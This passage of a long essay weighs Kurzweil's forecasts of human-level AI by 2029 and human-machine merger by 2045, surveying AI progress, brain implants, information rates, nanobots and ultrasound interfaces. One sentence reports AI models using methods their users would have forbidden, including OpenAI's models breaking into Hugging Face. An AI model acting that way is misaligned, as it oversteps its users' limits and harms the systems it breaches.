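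Some of this optimism may come from the public attention AI received after ChatGPT, since people who forecast AI for pleasure are likely to be enthusiasts. Researchers may err in the other direction by giving too much weight to the faults of their systems, which they know better than anyone. Both groups answered before the advances of 2026, so a survey taken now would probably give earlier dates.

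### AI at the end of 2026

Software now does much of the mental work Kurzweil had in mind. AI agents often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. AI has also solved famous open problems in mathematics, with proofs that other programs have checked step by step. Very few people could do such work, so on these tasks AI has already passed what most people would call human level.

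Success at the hardest tasks does not mean success at all of them. Marcus and Wadhwa (2022) proposed a bet that tests for breadth. Gary Marcus, the cognitive scientist who later criticized the declarations of 2026, offered it to Elon Musk after Musk said he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Vivek Wadhwa, a technology entrepreneur, matched the stake, and other supporters raised the pool to $500,000. Kevin Kelly offered to host the bet beside Kurzweil's, but Musk did not reply. He would have won if AI could do at least three of these five things by 2029:

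- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and answer questions about its plot and characters reliably
- work as a competent cook in any kitchen
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from instructions in ordinary language, without simply joining existing libraries together
- turn any proof from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

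In 2022 no AI system could do any of the five. By the end of 2026, AI models can discuss films and novels in detail, write programs of that length and translate research-level proofs into the formal language of a proof checker. A strict judge could still fail them on each of these tasks, because Marcus asked for reliability and the models still make mistakes. But Musk would now have a good chance of winning, three years before the deadline.

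Cooking remains the hardest of the five, because robots are much worse than people at handling unfamiliar rooms and objects. Kurzweil could object that human-level AI concerns mental tasks and that a cook also needs hands, but much of a cook's skill is mental, such as judging when a sauce is ready or noticing that the pan is too hot. If a machine has to do "anything a human can do", as Kurzweil told Science Friday, it has to make these judgements too.

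Even in desk work, AI lacks some ordinary human abilities. Today's models keep notes but do not learn lastingly from their work, as a new employee does who remembers last week's mistakes and needs less supervision each month. Nick Bostrom pointed out this weakness. The models also fail unpredictably, and can do excellent work on a hard problem and then make an error that no competent person would make. They sometimes use methods that their users would have forbidden, as OpenAI's models did when they broke into Hugging Face.

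A computer will therefore probably be able to pass Kapor's test by the end of 2029, although someone still has to organize the trial and find good judges. It is less certain that AI will match people at nearly all mental tasks by then. Even if that takes until the mid-2030s, Kurzweil will have come much closer than the 82% of respondents in 2006 who answered "more than fifty years" or "never".

### From 2029 to 2045

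If Kurzweil turns out to be right about human-level AI, many people will take it as a reason to trust his date for merger. How far they should depends on how many assumptions the two predictions share.

| Assumption | Human-level AI by 2029 | Merger by 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing keeps getting cheaper | Yes | Yes |
| Machines can match the brain's computing power | Yes | Yes |
| Developers can write or train software that thinks as well as people do | Yes | Yes |
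| Devices can exchange detailed signals with a very large number of neurons | No | Yes |
| Those devices stay safe and keep working in the brain for many years | No | Yes |
| Artificial neurons can take part in a particular person's thinking | No | Yes |
| Trials and regulators approve the devices for healthy people in time | No | Yes |
| Healthy people want them and can afford them | No | Yes |

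Success in 2029 would confirm the first three assumptions but would provide no direct evidence for the other five. A simple calculation shows how much this limits its effect. Let A stand for the assumptions about computing and AI, and B for those about the brain, medicine and demand. Then

P(merger) = P(A) × P(B given A).

Suppose someone thinks that AI has a 50% chance of reaching the human level and that, if it does, human and machine minds have a 5% chance of merging by 2045. The overall chance of merger by 2045 is then 2.5%. If AI does reach the human level, that chance rises to 5%, and it can rise further only if the second estimate changes. These numbers are only an illustration, and a reader whose second estimate is 40% would end up at 40%.

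Human-level AI could make B more likely by speeding up research on the brain. The success of the first prediction would then be stronger evidence for B than the calculation suggests. How much stronger depends on how much of the remaining work AI can do.

Human-level AI by 2029 would also show that Kurzweil predicted AI's progress better than most experts. But this is the question he knows best, since he has spent his career building software that recognizes text and speech. He has no such experience in neurosurgery, and his dates for medicine and nanotechnology have already slipped by a decade or two. A similar delay would move the merger from 2045 to between 2055 and 2065, even if the rest of his argument were sound.

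## Brain implants: what they can read and write

The link to the brain that a merger needs exists today only in early forms. The most capable are electrodes that surgeons place in the cortex. Paralysed people use them to move cursors, type and speak through a computer. Far fewer people have felt touch or seen light produced by an implant. On the five-grade scale, devices that read from the brain are grade 2, and a few experimental systems that also write touch to it are a narrow kind of grade 3.

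### From a spike to a word

A neuron signals by firing a spike, an electrical pulse that lasts about a thousandth of a second. An electrode close to the neuron detects the spike as a small dip in voltage. Most of the leading implants record from the motor cortex, which controls movement. When a paralysed person tries to move, the motor cortex still produces its usual activity, although the command never reaches the muscles.

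*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes, step by step, how an implanted system works when a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) tries to speak. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Surgeons placed four arrays of 64 electrodes, each electrode 1.5 millimetres long, in the part of the man's motor cortex that controls speech.

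1. The 256 electrodes each measure the voltage 30,000 times a second, which gives about 7.7 million measurements a second in all.
2. A filter removes the slow waves. The computer then counts a spike each time the voltage dips past a threshold, set at 4.5 times that electrode's typical level. It also measures the strength of the filtered signal. Every 20 milliseconds this yields 512 numbers, two for each electrode.
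3. A neural network, the decoder, turns those numbers into probabilities for the 39 speech sounds of American English, or for silence. It updates them every 80 milliseconds.
4. Language models search a vocabulary of 125,000 words for the sentence that best fits the sounds and also reads like English.

The last step works by combining two kinds of evidence. For a candidate sentence w and a recorded signal s, the system looks for the w with the highest value of

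P(s given w) × P(w).

The first term measures how well the sentence explains the brain activity, and the second measures how likely anyone is to say it. If the signal leaves it unclear whether the man said "I am getting hot" or "I am getting hat", the second term favors "hot". This term can also produce fluent mistakes. The man marked one sentence, "he was also creating a video game for killer whales", as only mostly correct.

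A cursor decoder can be much simpler. The first one the man used was a linear model, which in its basic form is

v = Wx + b,

where x is the list of numbers from the electrodes and v is the speed and direction of the cursor. The computer learns the weights W and the offset b from a short exercise in which he imagines moving towards targets on the screen. A small neural network later replaced this model and cut the time he needed to gain control each day from two minutes to less than one.

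Researchers train both decoders by pairing brain activity with a known intention. They can label the signals because they know which sentence or target they showed the participant. Private thoughts are much harder to label.

### Cursors and keyboards

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. To measure a cursor in bits per second, researchers usually ask the user to click on highlighted squares in a grid. With N squares, and with C correct clicks left after subtracting the wrong ones, the information rate over t seconds is

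C × log₂(N − 1) / t.

The man in Card and colleagues' study reached 2.9 bits per second with his implant on a grid of 14 by 14 squares, or one net correct click about every 2.6 seconds. With an eye tracker he reached 0.8 bits per second. On a 6 by 6 grid, however, he scored higher with the eye tracker (2.6) than with the implant (1.7), so scores from different tests are hard to compare.

Neuralink reports much higher rates. According to Tesla Mag, which compiles the company's announcements, Neuralink had 21 participants by January 28, 2026. The company said several had reached 8 to 10 bits per second, which it gave as the average for an able-bodied person using a mouse. One of them, Nick, passed 10 in his first week. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) adds that he used his implant to feed himself with a robotic arm.

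Some participants have also typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements that the software matches to letters. These are the company's own figures for its best users, and neither Tesla Mag nor Tesla North gives an error rate for the typing.

Neuralink's first implants lost much of their signal. The electrode threads in Noland Arbaugh, the first recipient, pulled back from his brain, and Musk said on the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024 that only 10 to 15% of the electrodes were working. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reported that about 400 of the second participant's 1,024 electrodes gave signals. Neuralink says that its fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 people, and that the device has caused no serious harm.

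On November 25, 2026, Neuralink announced that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved LINK, a pivotal trial of its brain implant. Regulators rely on these late-stage trials when they decide whether to allow sales, and the FDA has not approved the implant itself. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by the time of the announcement, and that people with ALS may be eligible for LINK. Neuralink did not say how many people the trial will enrol or when it will end.

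University researchers have reported slower typing with a measured error rate. In *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), two paralysed people tried to type on an ordinary keyboard layout. Both were in the BrainGate trial, which also includes the man with ALS and is run by a group of American universities and hospitals. The faster typist reached 110 characters (22 words) a minute, with 1.6% of words wrong, after as few as 30 practice sentences. The other reached 47 characters a minute, according to Nature Asia (2026).

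The faster typist had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, while the slower one had ALS and could not, according to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*. The device was therefore slower for the person who needed it more. *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* reports that earlier BrainGate users typed about 8 words a minute by steering a cursor to letters and 18 by imagining handwriting. Much of the improvement came from choosing a movement whose brain signals are easier to tell apart.

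### Speech, spoken and silent

Decoding attempted speech is faster than decoding typing. Over nearly two years, the man in Card and colleagues' study used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, averaging 56 words a minute. He had managed six or seven with his earlier methods, a head-controlled mouse and an interpreter who could understand him. He kept a full-time job and chose the implant over his other aids.

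The system's accuracy depends on how he uses it. When he read prompted sentences and tried to voice them, it got more than 99% of words right at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed the words silently, which tired him less, it got 96.5% right at about 50 words a minute. In daily conversation, he rated 53% of his sentences as exactly right without correction. He corrected another 13%, rated 26% as mostly right, and rejected the rest.

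More than 90% of the electrodes on each array still detected spikes after 19 months. But the study covers one man, whose carers spent about 20 minutes a day connecting cables to sockets in his skull and starting up a cart of computers.

Inner speech, the voice many people hear in their heads, is closer to what most people mean by a thought. *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses* (Kunz, Krasa and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the same kind of implant could decode it. Three people imagined saying sentences that appeared on a screen. Inner speech produced a weaker version of the pattern that attempted speech produces. The decoder got 14 to 33% of words wrong with a vocabulary of 50 words, and 26 to 54% wrong with a vocabulary of 125,000 words, which two of the three people tried.

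Kunz and colleagues also looked for inner speech in tasks where participants had not been told to use it. One woman memorized a row of three arrows before copying it with a joystick, and the researchers could decode the directions from activity in her speech cortex, probably because she was repeating "up, right, up" to herself. They could not do this with a single arrow, which needs no such rehearsal. When two other participants silently counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise during the count.

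When the researchers prompted free thought by asking people to think of a favourite film quotation or food, the decoder produced mostly gibberish. Nobody has yet turned undirected thinking into accurate, intelligible sentences. Better electrodes might help, but much of thinking may not be in words.

Unintended decoding is still a risk to privacy. Kunz and colleagues trained one decoder to treat inner speech as silence. They designed another to start only after the user thought a password, which it detected correctly 98.75% of the time. *Two Kinds of Mental Privacy* discusses Narayan Sankaran and Winston Chiong's distinction between decoding attempts to speak and decoding meaning. Attempts to speak are usually deliberate, whereas the brain represents meaning whether or not a person wants to communicate. An implant that let virtual neurons become part of someone's thinking would have to work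 with meaning, so the safeguards for speech implants would not be enough for a merger.

The table gathers the main results from people.

| Study | Task | People | Speed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuralink, as told by Tesla Mag | Moving a cursor | Several of 21 | 8 to just over 10 bits per second | Included in the rate |
| Neuralink, as told by Tesla Mag | Typing with imagined fingers | Some of 21 | Up to 40 words a minute | No figure |
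| Jude and colleagues | Typing with attempted finger movements | Faster of 2 | 22 words a minute | 1.6% of words |
| Card and colleagues | Voicing prompted sentences | 1 | 31 words a minute | Under 1% of words |
| Card and colleagues | Mouthing prompted sentences | 1 | 50 words a minute | 3.5% of words |
| Kunz and colleagues | Inner speech, 50 words | 3 | Own pace | 14 to 33% of words |
| Kunz and colleagues | Inner speech, 125,000 words | 2 | Own pace | 26 to 54% of words |

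### Other implants

Synchron, an American company, implants its device without opening the skull. Surgeons make a cut at the base of the neck and guide the device through a blood vessel to the brain (Fortune, 2023). The vessel wall separates the electrodes from individual neurons, so they pick up the combined activity of many cells. That is enough for clicks and simple choices. The surgery is easier than opening the skull, but the implant is slower to use.

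By March 2026, Chinese regulators had approved an invasive BCI for people with a form of partial paralysis, according to Scientific American, while the FDA had approved none for paralysis.

Paradromics, an American rival of Neuralink, advertises the highest rate: more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds, measured in animals using its SONIC benchmark. The rate measures how much a decoder could learn from the animals' brain activity, not how much a person could deliberately communicate, and the company warns that the result may not carry over to other uses. Neurotech Reports recorded that Paradromics first put its device into a person during epilepsy surgery, but the company has published no comparable rate for people.

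Neuralink is also collecting data that a deeper connection would need. The News International's *Neuralink brain implant trials reach 50,000 hours* reports that the company now trains its decoders on more than 50,000 hours of recordings from participants. In one experiment, engineers transferred a model from one person to another with 99% of its settings unchanged, and it outperformed the second person's existing decoder. Some of what a decoder learns about one brain therefore applies to another. But the recordings come from small patches of cortex that control movement, so they cannot show how other regions represent ideas.

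### Writing to the brain

An implant writes by sending a small current through an electrode, which makes the neurons around it fire. The sensation depends mostly on where the electrode is. Stimulating the part of the cortex that handles touch produces a tap or tingle that seems to come from a particular finger, while stimulating the visual cortex makes the person see a spot of light.

Restoring touch has produced the most practical results. In a study by Sharlene Flesher and colleagues (2021), a paralysed man controlled a robotic arm through electrodes in his motor cortex. When he gripped something, sensors in the robot's fingers triggered stimulation in the area of his brain that processes touch. With this feedback, the median time he took to pick up and move an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. *A neuroprosthesis for restoring hand movement and sensation* (Chandrasekaran, Wandelt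 and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that works with a person's own hand in complete tetraplegia, or paralysis of all four limbs.

Flesher's system meets the test for grade 3 because it sent information back to the man's brain without going through his sense organs. However, it conveyed only contact and pressure, and could not have been used to tell him a fact.

Vision implants can convey simple shapes. In 2020, Michael Beauchamp and colleagues stimulated electrodes on the visual cortex one after another, as if tracing a letter on someone's palm. Blind participants recognized up to 86 shapes a minute. This is close to the lowest of the four levels of cloud access, at which an answer appears as text in the mind's eye. But the person still has to read the letters, as a sighted person reads a screen.

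Musk told the Lex Fridman Podcast that 10,000 electrodes might give the equivalent of a megapixel image, because a device can shape the electric field between them, and that artificial sight could eventually surpass human eyes. But Ione Fine and Geoffrey Boynton (2024) simulated what a patient would see and found that even 45,000 electrodes produced a blurred picture, because neurons in the visual cortex do not act like pixels. In September 2024 the FDA gave Neuralink's vision implant, Blindsight, "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review, but by the end of October 2026 the company had not announced a date for a human trial.

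Memory implants come closer to thought. Robert Hampson and colleagues (2018) recorded from the hippocampus, a region needed for forming memories, in patients who already had electrodes there because of epilepsy. They identified the firing patterns that accompanied successful remembering and played similar patterns back while the patients studied new pictures. Memory performance improved by about 35%. The stimulation helped the brain store the pictures, but the patients still had to learn them by looking at them.

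Experiments on mice have gone further. In 2013 Steve Ramirez and colleagues used genetic engineering to make the neurons that fired while a mouse explored one box respond to light. They then switched those neurons back on with light while giving the mouse a shock in a different box. Afterwards the mouse froze in fear in the first box, where nothing bad had happened. The researchers had created a false association, but they built it from the mouse's own memory of the first box.

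Writing a new fact is much harder. The brain stores knowledge mostly in the strength of connections between neurons, while an electrode only makes cells fire. A fact such as a museum's address also draws on many regions, in a pattern that depends on what else the person knows. Nobody can identify which connections would have to change for a person to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street. Even with a map of those connections, a current strong enough to have an effect usually excites many neurons around the electrode at once.

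Writing facts into the brain will be harder to solve with training data than reading from it was. To decode the word "water", a researcher can ask someone to say it a hundred times and record their brain activity. Researchers can't collect similar examples of successfully inserted facts, because nobody has inserted one.

### Ten bits per second

People who promise that implants will speed up thinking assume that slow body parts, such as fingers and lips, hold the mind back. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister of the California Institute of Technology challenge this assumption in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*. They surveyed tasks from typing to memory contests and found that people convey about 10 bits per second in nearly all of them.

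*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that the figure measures how much uncertainty about the outcome a person removes each second, given a task and a set of possible actions. A very fast typist produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. Each character of English adds only about one bit, because readers can often guess the next letter, so the typist conveys about 10 bits per second. Small differences in how hard the fingers strike don't count, because they don't change the text.

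The senses take in far more, about a billion bits per second by Zheng and Meister's estimate, so only about one bit in a hundred million affects what a person does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a higher figure for speech, 39 bits per second across 17 languages. But *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) accounts for how much listeners can predict from context, and finds that English conversation carries about 13 bits per second.

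Conversation at 13 bits per second and 140 words a minute carries between 5 and 6 bits per word. The man in Card and colleagues' study, at 56 words a minute, conveys about 5 bits per second, and a Neuralink user who types 40 words a minute conveys about 4. The same user might score 10 bits per second with a cursor because the test highlights squares at random, so nobody can predict the next one. By this measure, implants have nearly restored the rate of communication that people lost to injury, but have not raised anyone's rate far above that level.

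Two objections bear on how far the estimate reaches. Sauerbrei and Pruszynski accept something like the limit for deliberate thought, but argue that the unconscious control of movement uses most of the neurons in the nervous system and carries far more information. Paradromics' *Why Brain Speed Doesn’t Limit BCI Potential* gives a number. It takes 14 groups of joints with 10 positions each, sampled 10 times a second:

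14 × log₂(10) × 10 ≈ 465 bits per second.

The calculation treats every position of the arm as unpredictable, but an arm halfway through a swing will almost certainly continue it, so the true figure must be lower. Paradromics also has an interest in the answer because it sells high-capacity implants, but it makes a good case that patients want more than the bare result of an action. Zheng and Meister suggest that a paralysed person could simply tell a robot to bring a beer to their lips. Many people would rather control the arm themselves, which requires a faster link.

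Neither objection shows that an implant would help people reason or decide faster, because the estimate covers exactly that kind of deliberate thought. If a person can make only about 10 bits' worth of choices each second, most of the capacity of a faster connection would go unused.

Musk's answer, which he gave on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that much of the brain's work consists of compressing rich ideas into a few syllables, which the listener then has to unpack. A direct link could skip both steps and send the whole idea. That would be a gain if ideas exist in complete form before people put them into words. But sending one would require decoding meaning, which current implants do only crudely, and the receiving brain would need a way to take in a pattern that another brain had formed. Musk acknowledged that compression may be useful, because it forces people to work out what matters.

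*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* gives a better reason for caution about the limit. All the existing estimates come from people using natural bodies and fixed tasks, and a new kind of interface might allow something different. Artificial circuits that did some of the thinking could produce their own results without waiting for the slow part. The gain from such a grade 4 device would come from the added circuits, and the speed of the link would matter only as far as those circuits needed to exchange signals with the cortex.

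### Musk's megabit

To reach the megabit per second that Musk suggested for about five years after the same 2024 interview, an implant would have to go from about 10 bits per second to a million. The number of doublings needed is

log₂(1,000,000 / 10) ≈ 16.6,

or about 17. Fitting them into five years would take a doubling every three and a half months or so.

Neuralink's best published rate in January 2026 was still just above 10 bits per second. To reach a megabit per second by August 2029, five years after the interview, the company would now have to double its rate about every two months. It announced a new record in October, but even a rate of 20 would remove only one of the 17 doublings. On October 30 Musk made a milder forecast, that the implant would beat the fastest human speech and typing within a few years. That is far more plausible because it needs only a few doublings.

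It is also unclear what the megabit would contain. At 5 or 6 bits a word, it equals about 175,000 words of conversation, or roughly two novels, every second. No one can compose text nearly that fast. An implant can easily record that fast, and Card and colleagues' electrodes already take 7.7 million measurements a second to produce about one word. But the extra data would be brain activity that the user had not chosen to send.

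### A channel for every neuron

Kurzweil's plan depends less on how fast a person can communicate than on how many neurons a device can reach. A Neuralink implant has about 1,000 channels, and the human cortex has about 16 billion neurons. Going from one to the other takes

log₂(16,000,000,000 / 1,000) ≈ 24 doublings.

That would take about 170 years at the historical doubling time for neural recordings, which is seven years according to *How advances in neural recording affect data analysis* by Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording (2011). To finish by 2045, the number of channels would have to double every nine to ten months.

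Most of those recordings came from animals, but human implants have not advanced much faster. The first BrainGate participant received 96 electrodes in 2004, and Arbaugh received 1,024 in 2024, a doubling about every six years. Neuralink plans to increase the number to 3,000. If it implanted that many in a person in 2027, three years after its first implant, its doubling time would be about two years. At that pace, implants would reach one channel per neuron in the 2070s. These figures count all implanted electrodes, but many may not work, as happened with Neuralink's first two participants.

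A merger probably doesn't need one channel per neuron, because many neurons fire in coordinated patterns and a sample can reveal what a much larger group is doing. A man in the BrainGate trial practised typing while researchers recorded from his motor cortex. *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex* reports that a few combined measures could summarize the activity, and that the activity followed tighter paths as he improved. Coordinated firing is why 256 electrodes are enough to decode speech, although speaking uses about 100 muscles and many neurons.

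Extra electrodes also add less new information when they are closer together. Paradromics measured its device's information rate using random subsets of its 420 electrodes, and found that the rate was still rising when it used all of them. It expects little redundancy until electrodes are within about 0.1 millimetres of each other. The cortex has an area of roughly 200,000 square millimetres, so a grid with that spacing at a single depth would need about 20 million electrodes.

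Brain implants can usefully be compared with the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres that connects the brain's two halves. The halves normally work together as one mind, although the bundle has only about one fibre for every 80 neurons in the cortex. An implant for a single sense may need even fewer connections, because each optic nerve has only about a million fibres.

| Target | Channels | Doublings from 1,000 | Time at one doubling every 7 years | Doubling time needed for 2045 |
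|---|---|---|---|---|
| As many as one optic nerve | 1 million | 10 | 70 years | 23 months |
| Grid over the whole cortex | 20 million | 14 | 100 years | 16 months |
| As many as the corpus callosum | 200 million | 18 | 120 years | 13 months |
| One per neuron | 16 billion | 24 | 170 years | 9 to 10 months |

The lower targets make 2045 less far-fetched, but all of them would require progress several times faster than in the past. The lower targets are also more convincing for reading than for writing. A sample of neurons can show what a group is doing, but writing a precise pattern requires control over which neurons fire, and an electrode cannot select among the neurons near it. The fibres of the corpus callosum avoid this problem because each one ends at particular cells, and the connections form and adjust as the brain develops. An implant added to an adult brain would need another way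 to connect to the right cells.

Implants also cover only a small part of the brain. The four arrays in Card and colleagues' study sit on about 40 square millimetres, a five-thousandth of the cortex, and much of the rest is hidden in folds. Surgeons cannot repeat the operation thousands of times to cover more, because each electrode damages a little tissue and can cause bleeding or scarring. This is one reason some companies hope to reach the brain with ultrasound or injectable devices instead.

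## Nanobots and links that need no brain surgery

Kurzweil expects nanobots to connect the neocortex to the cloud without surgery. In Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain* (2013), he described them as computerized devices "the size of blood cells". In the interview that PC Gamer quoted, he instead called them "robots the size of molecules". A red blood cell is thousands of times as wide as a small molecule, and only a device roughly the size of the cell would have room for a sensor, a power supply and a transmitter.

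Martins, Angelica and colleagues published the fullest plan for such a link in *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (2019). One of them worked at Kurzweil Technologies. They proposed a robot inside each of the brain's 86 billion neurons, one inside each of a similar number of supporting cells, and a much smaller one at each of about 240 trillion synapses, where neurons pass signals to one another. They thought this might be possible between 2039 and 2049. Nobody has built any of these robots, and the paper's pictures of them are artists' impressions.

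The plan has six requirements:

1. Someone has to manufacture the robots in enormous numbers.
2. The robots have to travel through the capillaries and cross into brain tissue.
3. They have to find the right cells.
4. They have to sense and stimulate neurons.
5. They need power and a way to exchange data with a computer outside the head.
6. They must do no harm for many years.

### Building a nanobot

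Martins and colleagues' robots would be made of diamond-like material in a "nanofactory", which does not exist either. The engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized this kind of manufacturing in *Engines of Creation* (1986), which described "assemblers", machines that would build objects by placing reactive molecules in exact positions. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, objected in *Scientific American* in 2001 that an assembler's fingers would be too fat to work in so small a space and too sticky to let go of the atoms they held.

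Drexler and Smalley debated the question in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Drexler said his machines would not have the fingers Smalley had described. They would bring molecules together and let chemistry join them, as ribosomes do when they build proteins in living cells. Smalley replied that ribosomes work in water and cannot make steel or silicon chips, and that Drexler had not explained what chemistry his machines would use without water. Ribosomes prove that some molecular machines are possible, but not that engineers can make the kind Drexler had in mind. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what molecular manufacturing would achieve.

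Kurzweil sided with Drexler in his 2005 book. Laboratories that make tiny devices for the body have mostly avoided the dispute by using ordinary chip-making methods, which produce much simpler machines.

### Steering through the blood

Magnets can steer a small robot through blood vessels. In 2025 Fabian Landers, Bradley Nelson and colleagues at ETH Zurich guided drug-carrying capsules through the arteries of pigs and the fluid around the brain in sheep. The capsules contained iron oxide, which responds to magnets. They were one to two millimetres across, about 200 times as wide as a capillary.

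Shrinking them would make them much harder to steer. The pull of a magnetic field on a robot grows with its volume, r³, while the drag of slow-moving fluid grows with its radius, r. Its speed v therefore follows

v ∝ r³ / r = r².

A capsule 200 times narrower would move 40,000 times more slowly in the same magnetic field. Corkscrew-shaped robots, which move forward when a rotating field spins them, lose less speed as they shrink. But a magnetic field pushes all similar robots within it in much the same way, so it cannot send billions of them to different neurons.

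### Crossing into the brain

The cells that line the brain's capillaries fit together so tightly that they keep out most drugs. This lining, the blood-brain barrier, would also stop most artificial devices, but some white blood cells can squeeze through it.

In *A nonsurgical brain implant enabled through a cell–electronics hybrid for focal neuromodulation* (2025), Yadav, Lee and colleagues used white blood cells to carry electronics into the brains of mice. The researchers, most of them at MIT, made discs 10 micrometres wide and bonded them to monocytes, white blood cells that move towards inflammation. They call the method "circulatronics". They first inflamed a spot deep in the brain by injecting a bacterial substance, which required surgery, and then injected two million of the cell-and-disc hybrids into a vein. Three days later, about 14,000 discs, or 0.7%, had lodged in the brain. Almost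 none arrived when the researchers injected discs without cells or left the brain uninflamed.

Near-infrared light from outside the head powers the discs, which stimulate nearby neurons. After 20 minutes of light pulses, the target area contained about 318 recently active cells per square millimetre, compared with 73 to 108 in mice that lacked the discs, the light or both. The effect faded within a few tens of micrometres of the target's edge.

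This is the closest anyone has come to Kurzweil's nanobot. It shows that an injection into a vein can deliver working stimulators to a chosen spot in a mouse's brain. But the discs cannot record, and they found their target only because it was inflamed. A healthy person's cortex has no inflammation to guide them. According to MIT News' *New therapeutic brain implants could defy the need for surgery*, the researchers hope to engineer other cells that seek out particular brain regions, and to add sensing later.

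The yield would also have to improve. At 0.7%, delivering one disc for each of the 16 billion neurons in the human cortex would take about 2.3 trillion hybrids, roughly a thousand times the number of monocytes in an adult's blood.

### Sensing, power and data

Researchers at Berkeley proposed "neural dust" in 2013 as a way to record from the brain without wires. Each mote contains a crystal that turns ultrasound into electricity. The voltage of a nearby nerve changes how strongly the crystal reflects the next pulse, so a receiver can read the nerve's activity from the echo. Martins and colleagues report that ultrasound could deliver more than ten million times as much power as radio waves to a device this small.

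The proposal called for motes 10 to 100 micrometres wide. Dongjin Seo and colleagues tested the idea in rats in 2016 with a mote 3 millimetres long, which they surgically placed on a nerve in the leg. In 2025, a group led by Alyosha Molnar at Cornell University reported a sensor about 0.3 millimetres long that recorded from the cortex of mice for a year, using light for both power and data. It still required surgery, and it is too long to pass through a capillary.

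Another approach is to inject a soft electronic mesh, sometimes called "neural lace", that unfolds inside the brain. Martins and colleagues cite experiments in which such meshes recorded from the same neurons for eight months and caused no lasting scarring after a year. The needle can be as thin as 0.1 millimetres, but it must enter through a hole in the skull.

Power becomes a serious problem when there are billions of devices. Yadav and colleagues' discs each collected about half a nanowatt from light that had passed through a whole mouse brain and skull, a distance of 6.5 millimetres. In an adult human, the scalp and skull alone are thicker than that. If one device in every neuron drew half a nanowatt continuously, together they would release 43 watts of heat, about twice as much as the brain itself. Devices at every synapse would together release 120 kilowatts. A nanobot at each synapse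 would have to use thousands of times less power than the circulatronics discs.

### Room in the skull

Martins and colleagues give each synapse robot a volume of half a cubic micrometre. For 240 trillion robots, that comes to

2.4 × 10¹⁴ × 0.5 µm³ ≈ 120 cm³.

The design also includes 30 cubic centimetres of optical fibre to carry the data. Together, the robots and fibre would take up about as much space as all the fluid around the brain, and an adult skull doesn't have that much empty space. A link with far fewer devices would fit easily, and sampling only some of the neurons may be enough for a merger.

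Long-term safety is mostly unknown even for simple devices. Yadav and colleagues found no toxic effects six months after putting discs directly into the brains of mice, but the six-month group had only two animals. The hybrids they injected into the blood cleared from the body within ten days. A lasting implant would need discs that detach from their carrier cells and stay behind.

### Merge Labs and ultrasound

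Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, proposes to connect with neurons "using molecules instead of electrodes" and to carry the signals by ultrasound, according to a company statement quoted in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI invests in brain-computer interface developer Merge Labs* (2026). It does not plan to send robots into the brain. Altman may want a device that only reads brain signals. Buntz (2025), in *Altman's rumored brain interface startup chases thought-to-ChatGPT dreams*, quotes him as saying he would like to think something and have ChatGPT respond.

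Existing ultrasound systems measure brain activity indirectly. Sound waves bounce off moving red blood cells, and a computer uses the echoes to map blood flow. Active neurons need more blood, so the map shows which areas are busy. Infobae's *Exingeniero de Neuralink lanzó startup que compite con empresas de chips cerebrales* (2026) reports that members of the team behind Merge had already used this method to detect signals related to hearing in people with brain injuries.

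According to Zhang (2026), in *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases*, local blood volume starts to rise half a second to two seconds after a stimulus and peaks after four to six seconds. Better equipment cannot remove this delay, because it comes from the blood vessels. Zhang reports that researchers used a probe placed over an opening in a monkey's skull to decode which of eight directions it intended to move in, with more than 70% accuracy. A choice among eight options at 70% accuracy conveys about 1.3 bits. Even at one choice per second, that would be about an eighth of the rate of the best electrode implants.

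### The skull

Bone makes the problem worse. The human skull weakens ultrasound by a factor of 4.5 to 64, depending on the person and the part of the skull, according to *Controlled noninvasive modulation of deep brain regions in humans*. An imaging pulse has to cross the bone on the way in and out, so the combined factor is about 20 to 4,000.

The skull also blurs the picture. The finest detail an ordinary ultrasound image can show is about one wavelength,

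λ = c / f,

where c is the speed of sound in tissue, about 1,540 metres per second, and f is the frequency. At 15 megahertz the wavelength is 0.1 millimetres, which matches the resolution that Merge's co-founder Sumner Norman quoted to Core Memory. A cube of cortex that size holds about 44 neurons. Bone absorbs high frequencies most strongly, so devices that work through the skull usually operate at only one or two megahertz. At 1.5 megahertz the wavelength is about a millimetre, and a cube that size holds about 44,000 neurons.

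Several groups made progress in imaging the brain through intact skulls in 2026. *Towards Transcranial Functional Ultrasound Imaging Through the Adult Skull* (Vienneau, Weeks and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in brain blood volume in 13 healthy adults as they held their breath, which affects blood flow far more than a passing thought does. Aleph's *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (2026) presents a detailed three-dimensional image of the blood vessels in a living person's brain, made by tracking microbubbles. The image shows anatomy, not brain activity.

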